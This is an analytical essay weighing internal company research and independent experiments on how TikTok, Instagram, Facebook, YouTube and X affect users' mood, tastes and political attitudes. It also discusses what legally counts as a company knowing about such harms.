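Some employees tested the feed themselves. One followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain, and after 20 minutes the feed was full of negative videos. The employee had been in high spirits and reported that the experience made them sadder. The sadness is one person's impression, but the test shows how quickly the feed responded to a user who sought out such accounts.

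The strongest evidence concerns TikTok's time-limit tool, which prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. TikTok released and promoted the tool even though, in an experiment, teenagers' average daily use fell only from 108.5 minutes to 107, or about 1.4 per cent. The company had planned to revisit the design if use fell by more than 10 per cent, according to the complaint as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, and an executive had approved the tool only on condition that it had little effect on the company's core metrics. Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok judged the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

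The experiment showed that the prompt hardly worked, but not why. Teenagers may have ignored it because they were enjoying themselves, or because they wanted to stop and couldn't. Only the second would be compulsive use, and TikTok would have had to ask them to find out. Someone at the company evidently favoured the second explanation, writing in an internal document that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time.

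TikTok accused the state of cherry-picking misleading quotes and taking outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to its safeguards for teenagers, including the default time limit.

### Project Mercury

Project Mercury is the most important of the internal studies because it was an experiment on how people felt. In the 2020 test, people reported better moods after a week off Facebook. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the project began in 2019 and was meant to explore the apps' effects on polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social life. An early version of the Reuters story, carried by The Express Tribune, said the study also covered Instagram, but the internal sentence it quoted mentioned only Facebook.

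The result became public through *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which lawyers for several American school districts filed that November. They allege that Meta stopped the work and buried the result, and according to Legal Reader they also accuse the company of lying to Congress about what it knew. Firstpost quotes an employee's objection that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face. Meta's opponents in the lawsuit selected these excerpts from its documents, and the sentence about the result gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

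Meta says Mercury was a pilot that ended because it had failed to remove expectation effects. People may feel better after quitting because they expect to.

The claim that the one-week test was a pilot is plausible, since the filing itself alleges that Meta cancelled later stages of the project. Briefly's *Meta knows how bad its sites are for kids, say lawyers* mentions a 2019 plan in which Meta asked randomly chosen users to stay off for a month, and the test may have been a trial run for something similar. Whether Meta was wrong to stop after that test depends on what it owed its users.

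The point about expectations is harder to assess from Mercury alone. Meta could have asked participants beforehand how they expected to feel, and checked whether only the pessimists improved. It could also have changed the feeds of volunteers who had agreed to a change without being told what it would be or when it would happen. This would have kept the main advantage of the contagion experiment and avoided its consent problem, but it would have tested the effect of a different feed rather than the absence of Facebook.

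### Independent deactivation experiments

Similar experiments by other researchers are the best available test of Meta's reply. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid some of them to leave for four weeks. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) reports that those who left were more satisfied with their lives and spent more time with their families, but that most of them went back afterwards. Their return doesn't prove compulsive use, since their friends were still on Facebook. The published paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), put the improvement in wellbeing at 0.09 standard deviations.

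A much larger study followed in autumn 2020, with Meta's participation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

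Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Allcott and colleagues published the same main estimates in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in November 2026.

The researchers compared these results with seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The effects in those experiments ranged from almost none (Mosquera and colleagues) to large (Lambert and colleagues), and both of those studies had small samples.

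| Experiment | What people gave up | People in the analysis | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquera and colleagues | Facebook, 1 week | 151 | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Instagram, 5 extra weeks | 13,480 | 0.041 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Facebook, 5 extra weeks | 17,802 | 0.060 |
| Allcott's 2018 experiment | Facebook, 4 weeks | 1,637 | 0.09 |
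| Lambert and colleagues | Social media, 1 week | 140 | 0.47 |
| Seven earlier experiments combined | 1 to 4 weeks | 5,456 | 0.11 |

An effect of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. That is 22 per cent of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is 15 per cent. (The working paper swaps these two percentages.) Both effects are small, but leaving an app costs much less than therapy.

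The design deals with part of Meta's objection. Everyone in the experiment had agreed to leave the app and had done so for at least a week, so a general feeling of having done a healthy detox should have affected both groups. But the longer group knew they were staying away for longer, and Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule out that this influenced the answers. The prospect of an extra $125 may also have cheered up some people in the longer group.

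Expectations could therefore explain some, perhaps much, of Mercury's result. But a better-designed study that reduced this problem still found a small improvement. The direction of Mercury's finding was therefore probably right, and nothing in the later research suggests that the effect on an average user was large.

A much larger deactivation experiment also complicates the allegation that Meta buried Mercury's findings. Meta helped run the experiment in the same year as Mercury and agreed that it could not block publication. But the study was mainly about politics, and its results on mood did not appear until April 2025.

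Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent three-quarters of it that way. The experiments therefore mostly measured the effects of swapping one app for another. Giving up all such apps might do more good or less.

When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to the data from the same study, the answers were wrong in unpredictable ways, and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens correlational evidence in general, including both TikTok's findings about compulsive use and the null results that Odgers cited in Instagram's defence.

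### What an average leaves open

An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt slightly better without Facebook. It could also mean that 6 people in 100 improved by a full standard deviation, which is a lot, and the other 94 didn't change. Or 10 could have improved by that much while 4 got worse by as much, perhaps because they lost touch with friends.

Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for men and for older women were less than half that and could have been due to chance. This fits the concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the evidence that the groups really differed was borderline. Leaving Facebook improved mood more among people over 35. Nobody in either experiment was under 18, so the results can't confirm or refute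 what Instagram's surveys suggested about teenagers.

It is also unclear whether unhappy people gain more from leaving. The 2018 experiment found that they did, but the larger one found no significant difference between people who started out better or worse off. Both comparisons are too coarse to show whether a small group suffers serious harm. Suppose that Facebook made 2 per cent of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else. If everyone left, the average would improve by only 0.02 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment, the most precise so far, had a margin of error of about 0.03, so it would probably have missed an effect that small. People in a crisis may also be less likely to join a study, and fewer than one in a hundred of those invited completed this one.

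*What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) says there is no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. They could still seriously harm a minority, and if a product has a billion users, 2 per cent is 20 million people.

These experiments also removed one person at a time from networks that everyone else still used. Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, in a paper summarised in NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, distinguish whether ordinary use is safe for an individual from whether social media caused the rise in mental illness among young people in the early 2010s. Deactivation studies address the first question but can't answer the second, because a teenager who leaves alone may miss out on what her friends are doing, while a whole class that leaves together may find other ways to meet. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s comes closer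 to testing the second, but it left no comparison group of Australians of the same age who could still have accounts.

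## What companies' research showed about tastes and political views

Facebook's internal researchers on politics tracked which groups people joined, which posts spread and what political parties chose to post. The findings that have become public include much less about whether anyone's opinions changed. Outside researchers have tested this directly, and several of their largest experiments found no effect on opinions.

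### Recommendations to join extremist groups

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence in them. According to her presentation, 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the figure public in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Other employees told them the problem wasn't unique to Germany or to groups.

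The number presumably comes from logs of how people joined, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or self-knowledge. But some of the people who joined through a recommendation would have joined anyway. Suppose 100 people join extremist groups, 64 of them through a recommendation, and half of those 64 (an invented share) would otherwise have found the groups by searching. Recommendations then caused 32 of the 100 joins. To find the real share, Facebook would have had to turn off group recommendations for a random set of users and count how many still joined. The figure also can't show whether membership changed people's views, since many may have joined because they already held extremist ones.

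A 2018 Facebook presentation made a broader claim: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." It predicted that, if nothing changed, the company would show people more and more divisive material to hold their attention. One cause was that the ranking system counted each action, so someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on it than someone who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average.

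Facebook's engineers proposed reducing the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried about the effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Mark Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80 per cent, according to people briefed on the meeting. Facebook told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it had learned a lot since 2016 and had strengthened its policies.

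### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the main feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than talking to each other. Comments, likes and reshares had also fallen throughout 2017, which was a reason for the change that Facebook publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the new measure, called "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a substantial comment, a message or a full reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

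Under this system, before any multipliers, a post with 1,000 likes earned 1,000 points, while a post with 100 likes and 50 long, furious comments earned 1,600.

Facebook had some research behind the weights. It had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to KVIA. But respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers more than it supports the 30 points.

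In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had expected. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to produce them. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists shared his concern, and found that misinformation,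 toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula weighted heavily.

Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the ranking change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

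These reports are important because they concern the people who write the posts, whom user experiments usually leave out. They are fairly weak evidence of cause, because a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame Facebook, and nobody had a comparison group of parties under the old ranking. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the Catalan crisis alone could have caused that.

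In 2017, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes when ranking posts, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The company saw an emoji as a sign of a stronger emotional response than a like because tapping one took an extra step, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The angry face counted as much as the heart. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse, according to a passage of the Post's article reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*,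 a blog summary of the Post's findings.

The best internal evidence on ranking comes from tests of a feature that favoured posts likely to attract shares and comments further down a chain of reshares. Reducing the feature's influence on political and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not want to launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful" interactions. The tests showed that ranking affected what spread, but they did not measure what readers believed afterwards.

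Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), the company also denied that it systematically ignored inconvenient research and accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations.

### "Carol's Journey to QAnon"

In July 2019, a Facebook researcher opened a test account for Carol Smith, an imaginary 41-year-old conservative mother in North Carolina. Carol followed Fox News, Melania Trump and some humour groups that mocked liberals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) reports that within a day, the pages Facebook recommended to her had become what the study called "quite troubling". On the second day, Facebook recommended a group linked to QAnon, a conspiracy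 theory about a secret ring of paedophiles among leading Democrats. The researcher did not have Carol join, because the character wasn't drawn to conspiracy theories. A week later, her feed was full of extreme and conspiratorial posts anyway, many of them from dubious groups run from abroad or by people with a record of breaking Facebook's rules. After three weeks, the researcher called her feed a constant flow of misleading and polarising content, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

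The test shows that Facebook's software would quickly recommend a QAnon group to a new account with mainstream conservative interests. Carol hadn't searched for the group or shown any interest in conspiracies, so her own choices don't explain the recommendation well. They also explain her later feed less well than it might seem, because she had turned the group down.

The study does not show how often this happened to real women like Carol. A new account has no friends and almost no history, so the system can base its recommendations on little except the few pages the account follows and whatever is popular with other people who follow them. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* says that the study used several new accounts, but all the ones it describes followed conservative pages. A matching set with liberal or non-political interests would have shown how much of the result was specific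 to conservatives. To find out whether recommendations made people believe in QAnon, Facebook would have had to withhold them from some real users at random and survey both groups later.

People also joined groups through invitations from other users, not just through the recommender. One QAnon supporter sent over 377,000 group invitations in less than five months. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations a day, then removed the limit because it had significantly slowed the growth of groups.

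Facebook called the Carol study an example of its commitment to studying and improving its platform. The researcher had proposed removing content with known conspiracy references, among other measures. An employee who left in late 2020 complained that Facebook had known for over a year how quickly its recommendations could lead people to conspiracy theories, but had only just banned groups like QAnon. In October 2020, Zuckerberg promised to stop recommending political groups. Stone later said Facebook had stopped recommending new ones, but The Markup found in January and again in June 2021 that Facebook had not fully kept the promise, according to the campaign group Media Matters.

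### YouTube's attempt to expand tastes

YouTube's engineers built a recommendation system intended to broaden viewers' tastes. The New Statesman reported that Minmin Chen of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, told a conference in February 2019 that a new algorithm called Reinforce could "lead the users towards a different state". According to a New York Times article discussed by Hmm Daily (2019), YouTube was worried that viewers would get bored with familiar videos, and wanted to increase engagement over time by predicting which recommendations would "expand their tastes".

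This is a working system similar to the planning rankers described earlier, although it never ran all of YouTube's recommender. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the method, which Chen and her colleagues published. The system condenses a user's watch history into a list of numbers, s, and represents each of about a million videos as another list, v. The probability of choosing a video, π, is proportional to exp(s·v / T). A higher T spreads the choices more widely. Training makes the system more likely to choose videos that led to more watching.

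YouTube shows several videos at once, so the researchers also multiplied each training step by K(1 − π)^(K − 1), where K is the number of places on the list and π is the video's chance of being picked for any one place. With ten places, the multiplier is about 9 for a video with a 1 per cent chance and about 0.02 for a video with a 50 per cent chance. The second video is almost certain to appear somewhere on the list already, so promoting it further would gain little. Training therefore concentrates on less obvious choices, which is one way a recommender can move beyond what a viewer usually watches.

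Chen's phrase may be less sinister than it sounds. In reinforcement learning, a "state" is the system's summary of the situation, which here is the user's watch history. A viewer enters a different state whenever she watches something unusual for her, whether she has discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one. The study's main measure was time spent watching, which can't separate the two. Chen's remark is good evidence of what YouTube was trying to do, but much weaker evidence that anyone's tastes changed.

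In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. That December, it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations, excluding those from channels they subscribed to, had fallen by an average of 70 per cent. The drop shows how much control YouTube had over one route to those videos. It doesn't measure the change in total viewing, because people could still find them through searches, subscriptions or links.

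YouTube also cited internal tests in its defence. As Hmm Daily understood the claim, people who watched an extreme video were then shown, on average, a less extreme one. That doesn't refute the charge that YouTube led people from moderate videos to extreme ones, because if one video in a hundred is extreme, even a random recommendation after an extreme video will almost always be milder.

Studies of YouTube's audience give less reason to blame the company than its own argument did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) summarises several that found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which suggests they were looking for such material. The experiments mentioned earlier, on a YouTube-like site, found no polarising effect from short sessions. In *Susan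 Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger warns critics against repeating the industry's own exaggerated account of its power. He thinks the available videos matter too, because a viewer who liked politics but not clips from mainstream television was bound to be offered a certain type of content.

These findings make it unlikely that YouTube routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists. But studies using data from after January 2019 can't show what the earlier system did. Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent choice, because viewers may have found the channel through an earlier recommendation.

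### Experiments on political attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the experiment, which had more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Those who moved spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

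A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims. Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also didn't change their attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. This second result doesn't fit well with the view of Facebook's data scientists, who had singled out reshares as a cause of the trouble.

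In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left users feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06), but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18).

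Each person saw both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the result. The result is the best independent support for the warning that engagement ranking favours outrage, although it comes from another platform. But a feeling reported straight after reading a tweet may not last until the evening. Re-ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see made the feed less angry and less partisan, though it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

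Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of hostile political posts in people's real feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could move posts up or down. After three normal days, the researchers spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic views down some users' feeds and adding such posts to others' feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for the first estimate is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

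Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger of about five points out of 100, but the effect on emotions was no longer detectable when the study ended. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of rising partisan hostility in America. However, they measured that change the day after a week-long experiment, and it may fade, while the national trend has lasted for decades.

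They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts as a whole got more than other posts. This contradicts what the Spanish parties told Facebook. If the finding holds more widely, a ranking system can fill a feed with hostility just by favouring political posts.

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues came closest to testing a platform's ranking as a whole. As described earlier, people who switched to the ranked feed shifted to the right overall. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change. The ranked feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27 per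 cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations.

| Experiment | People | Length | What changed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each of Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Ranked feed to chronological | None detected |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | 23,377 on Facebook | During the 2020 election | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
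| Milli and colleagues | 806 on Twitter | About 20 tweets per survey | Ranked and chronological tweets compared | 0.17 standard deviations worse feeling towards the other side, right after reading |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | Hostile posts moved down, or added | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Chronological feed to ranked, or the reverse | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; none for the reverse |

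### What the experiments could have missed

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years stop using it. Such a test may miss the ranking's lasting effects, because people keep following accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues found that after seven weeks with X's ranked feed, the accounts people followed would have given them 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in a chronological feed than the comparison group would have seen. Facebook's recommendations may have had a similarly lasting effect on which groups people joined.

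The autumn of 2020 was also an unusual time to test Facebook. The company was using emergency "break glass" measures to slow dangerous content around the election, and later reversed as many as 22 of them. The ranked feed in the experiments may therefore have shown less untrustworthy content than usual, which could partly explain why people saw more of that content without the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues raise another problem, which a longer experiment wouldn't solve. Users of both feeds read posts written for the ranked one. If every party went from 50 to 80 per cent negative posts, as the Polish one said it had, people with a chronological feed would see 80 per cent negative posts and people with a ranked feed perhaps 85. An experiment comparing the two groups would measure the effect of the extra five points but miss the effect of the thirty-point increase that reached both.

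So Facebook's researchers could have been right that the 2018 formula made political content nastier, while Guess and colleagues were right that changing one person's feed made no detectable difference to that person's attitudes. An average over tens of thousands of users could also hide a serious effect on the few who joined extremist groups.

These explanations don't resolve every conflict. Gauthier and colleagues turned ranking on as well as off, and hostility between the parties didn't change in either case, even though opinions on current issues did. If engagement ranking strongly drove individuals apart, as the 2018 presentation suggested, seven weeks of it should probably have had some effect on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, but they targeted the most hostile posts directly. The group shown fewer of these posts saw 91 per cent fewer than its comparison group,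 a much larger difference than ordinary ranking makes. People who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, which is some evidence that ranking does drive people apart, but leaving removes much more than the ranking.

To measure an effect on a whole society, a company would have to change the ranking in some randomly chosen cities or countries and leave it alone in others. Facebook reduced the influence of long reshare chains in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, but it presumably chose them because it was already worried about them. Comparing them with other countries would therefore not reliably show the effect of the change.

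## What it means for a company to know

Whether a company knew about a harm is separate from whether it caused the harm. Instagram's surveys may prove that Meta had reason to worry that the app made teenagers unhappy, even though they couldn't prove that it did. Courts also require different kinds of knowledge for different legal claims, and a company can have one kind without another.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, avoidance and intent

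A company has actual knowledge of something when its people are aware of it. In a deposition, a lawyer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Meta knew that "problematic use" seriously affected a significant share of the people on its platforms, and he said yes. The exchange appears in *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which a judge refused to dismiss 29 states' claims against Meta before trial.

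Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a reasonable company would have found it out. Snapchat once had a filter that printed the user's speed on a photo, and it encouraged people to share high-speed pictures. A reasonable company would expect some drivers to speed for the picture, even without a study. An appeals court let a claim over the filter proceed, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. In March 2026, jurors in a Los Angeles case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram's design was likely to be dangerous to minors, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). The form covered both possibilities in one question, so the jurors' answer doesn't show whether they thought Meta knew of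 the danger or only should have known.

A company is wilfully blind if it takes deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact, and American courts treat this much like actual knowledge. The states accused Meta of wilful blindness about children under 13, whom its rules exclude. When Meta disabled an account because the owner seemed too young, it could often tell which other accounts were linked to that account or probably belonged to the same person. The states say Meta chose not to act on those links. A 2020 internal memo warned that knowing about underage users without acting put the company's compliance with children's privacy law at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Meta replied that parents often link their accounts to their children's, and that its predictions about who owns an account are unreliable for individual users. The judge left the question for trial.

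A company intends an outcome only if it aims for it. According to an internal Meta document, teenagers are sensitive to the pleasant effects of dopamine, and "This presents opportunities for us." This suggests a plan to use teenagers' biology to attract them, but not a wish to hurt them. California law allows punitive damages even without such a wish, because malice can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. Before K.G.M.'s jury could consider punitive damages, it had to find "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud, and it did so for both Meta and YouTube, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages.

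### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose a junior researcher finds that late-night notifications keep teenagers awake, and an executive who has never seen the finding tells a reporter that notifications are harmless. The executive isn't lying, even though someone at the company knows the statement is false. Meta drew this distinction when it argued that some employees' beliefs could not be attributed to the executives who had denied that its products were addictive. The judge found evidence that the speakers themselves may have known, so she did not have to decide whether to combine what different people knew. Zuckerberg and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had both received a 2019 email with statistics about problematic use. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had written about "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction".

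The questions about design and warnings in K.G.M.'s case concerned what Meta knew or should have known, and named no individual employee. This is reasonable, because a company can arrange for its researchers' findings to reach the people who make design decisions. If it doesn't, the fact that only a low-ranking researcher knew is a poor excuse.

It is harder to establish what a company knows when its findings are scattered across teams. One team might know that notifications increase use after midnight, and another that use after midnight makes teenagers sleep less, while nobody has connected the two. But a reasonable company would probably have connected them, so the company could have constructive knowledge that notifications reduce teenagers' sleep. It makes less sense to combine the findings to prove a lie or a plan, because either requires at least one person who understood the whole.

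A company that keeps the teams apart on purpose is closer to wilful blindness. Jason Sattizahn, who had worked as a researcher at Meta for six years, told a Senate subcommittee that the company isolated sensitive research in this way (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said Meta's law enforcement team had investigated the use of the company's camera glasses in the 2025 New Orleans attack but was not allowed to share its findings with product teams.

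An executive can also receive a warning and not believe it. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg testified that anecdotal examples had not convinced him that cosmetic filters would be harmful. If he rejected the warning honestly, he didn't know that the filters were harmful. But he knew that people had raised the possibility, which is a reason to run a test.

### What different documents prove

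A randomised result, such as Project Mercury's, is the strongest evidence of harm. It is also good evidence that the company knew, if decision-makers saw it. A survey is weaker evidence of harm, but makes it hard for a company to deny that it knew of a complaint. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56 per cent of the teenage users surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This gave Meta a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use, which complicates the claim that the company profited from it.

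As evidence of harm, a warning memo is only as good as the information its author had. But it can be better evidence of what a company knew than an experiment that never left the research team, because it shows that someone identified a problem and told particular people about it on a particular date. The 2020 memo also recommended a remedy, so it's harder for Meta to argue that it didn't know what to do.

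A joke or an angry chat message is usually the weakest evidence. "IG is a drug," one Meta employee wrote, adding that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine in a review. The metaphor proves almost nothing about Instagram's effects. The description of the review is more useful because, if accurate, it shows that the employee raised the subject with Mosseri directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the trade group NetChoice support Meta in the case, but they make a fair point in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that opponents can present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion.

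### Knowing that some users are harmed, and knowing which

In a survey Sattizahn ran on Facebook Marketplace, 0.16 per cent of users reported physical threats or assaults in a month. Marketplace had about a billion shoppers, so that would be 1.6 million people. If the estimate is roughly right, Facebook knew roughly how many users had been threatened or assaulted without knowing who they were.

Negligence law usually requires a company to know only of a general danger. The jury in K.G.M.'s case considered the danger to minors in general and did not have to find that Meta knew anything about her. A company designs its product and writes its warnings for all its users, so it can improve both without knowing which of them would otherwise be hurt. If the law required that knowledge, a company could escape liability by avoiding learning who its victims were.

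The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is an exception. It applies to a general-audience site only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. According to an internal document, Facebook had about 5 million monthly web visitors under 13 in the United States, but that figure doesn't identify which accounts belonged to children. Even when an account's owner changes the birth date to show an age under 13, the evidence is disputed. A Meta employee reported that 70 per cent of such accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, with the owners trying to get them deleted. Up to 30 per cent might belong to children, and Meta might not know which ones.

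Knowing which user is being harmed makes a moral difference. A company can defend a product that hurts a few people by pointing to its benefits for many others. That defense is weak when the company's systems have identified a particular girl as vulnerable to diet videos and it could stop showing them to her without taking anything from anyone else. If it kept showing them, it would be knowingly using her weakness to keep her attention.

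Often, though, the information is in the user model but no employee has looked at it. A company that uses an inference to sell advertising can hardly claim ignorance when the same inference could protect someone. Meta's 2020 memo made a similar point about the company using matched accounts for advertising but not for checking ages. But identifying vulnerable people requires surveillance. The legal scholar Jess Miers warns in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that liability could lead websites to monitor users for vulnerability and give some of them a different service.

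### Whether liability discourages research

In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal published Instagram's research, Zuckerberg emailed two senior colleagues that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them", according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026). The comparison was weak, since Apple doesn't run a large social network, but the incentive he described is real. A company that studies harm creates evidence for its opponents, which it could avoid by not looking. If courts punish companies for what they find, companies may stop looking, and users would be worse off. A March 2026 news report, which Currier reposted, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also invested heavily in research on the effects of their models.

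There is good evidence that Meta narrowed its research. Sattizahn testified in September 2025 that, after Frances Haugen's disclosures, researchers studying sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage. In his first studies of Meta's virtual reality headsets, 44 per cent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, reported by 39 per cent, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. Women were about twice as likely as men to say that harm had caused them anxiety or stress. He said Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

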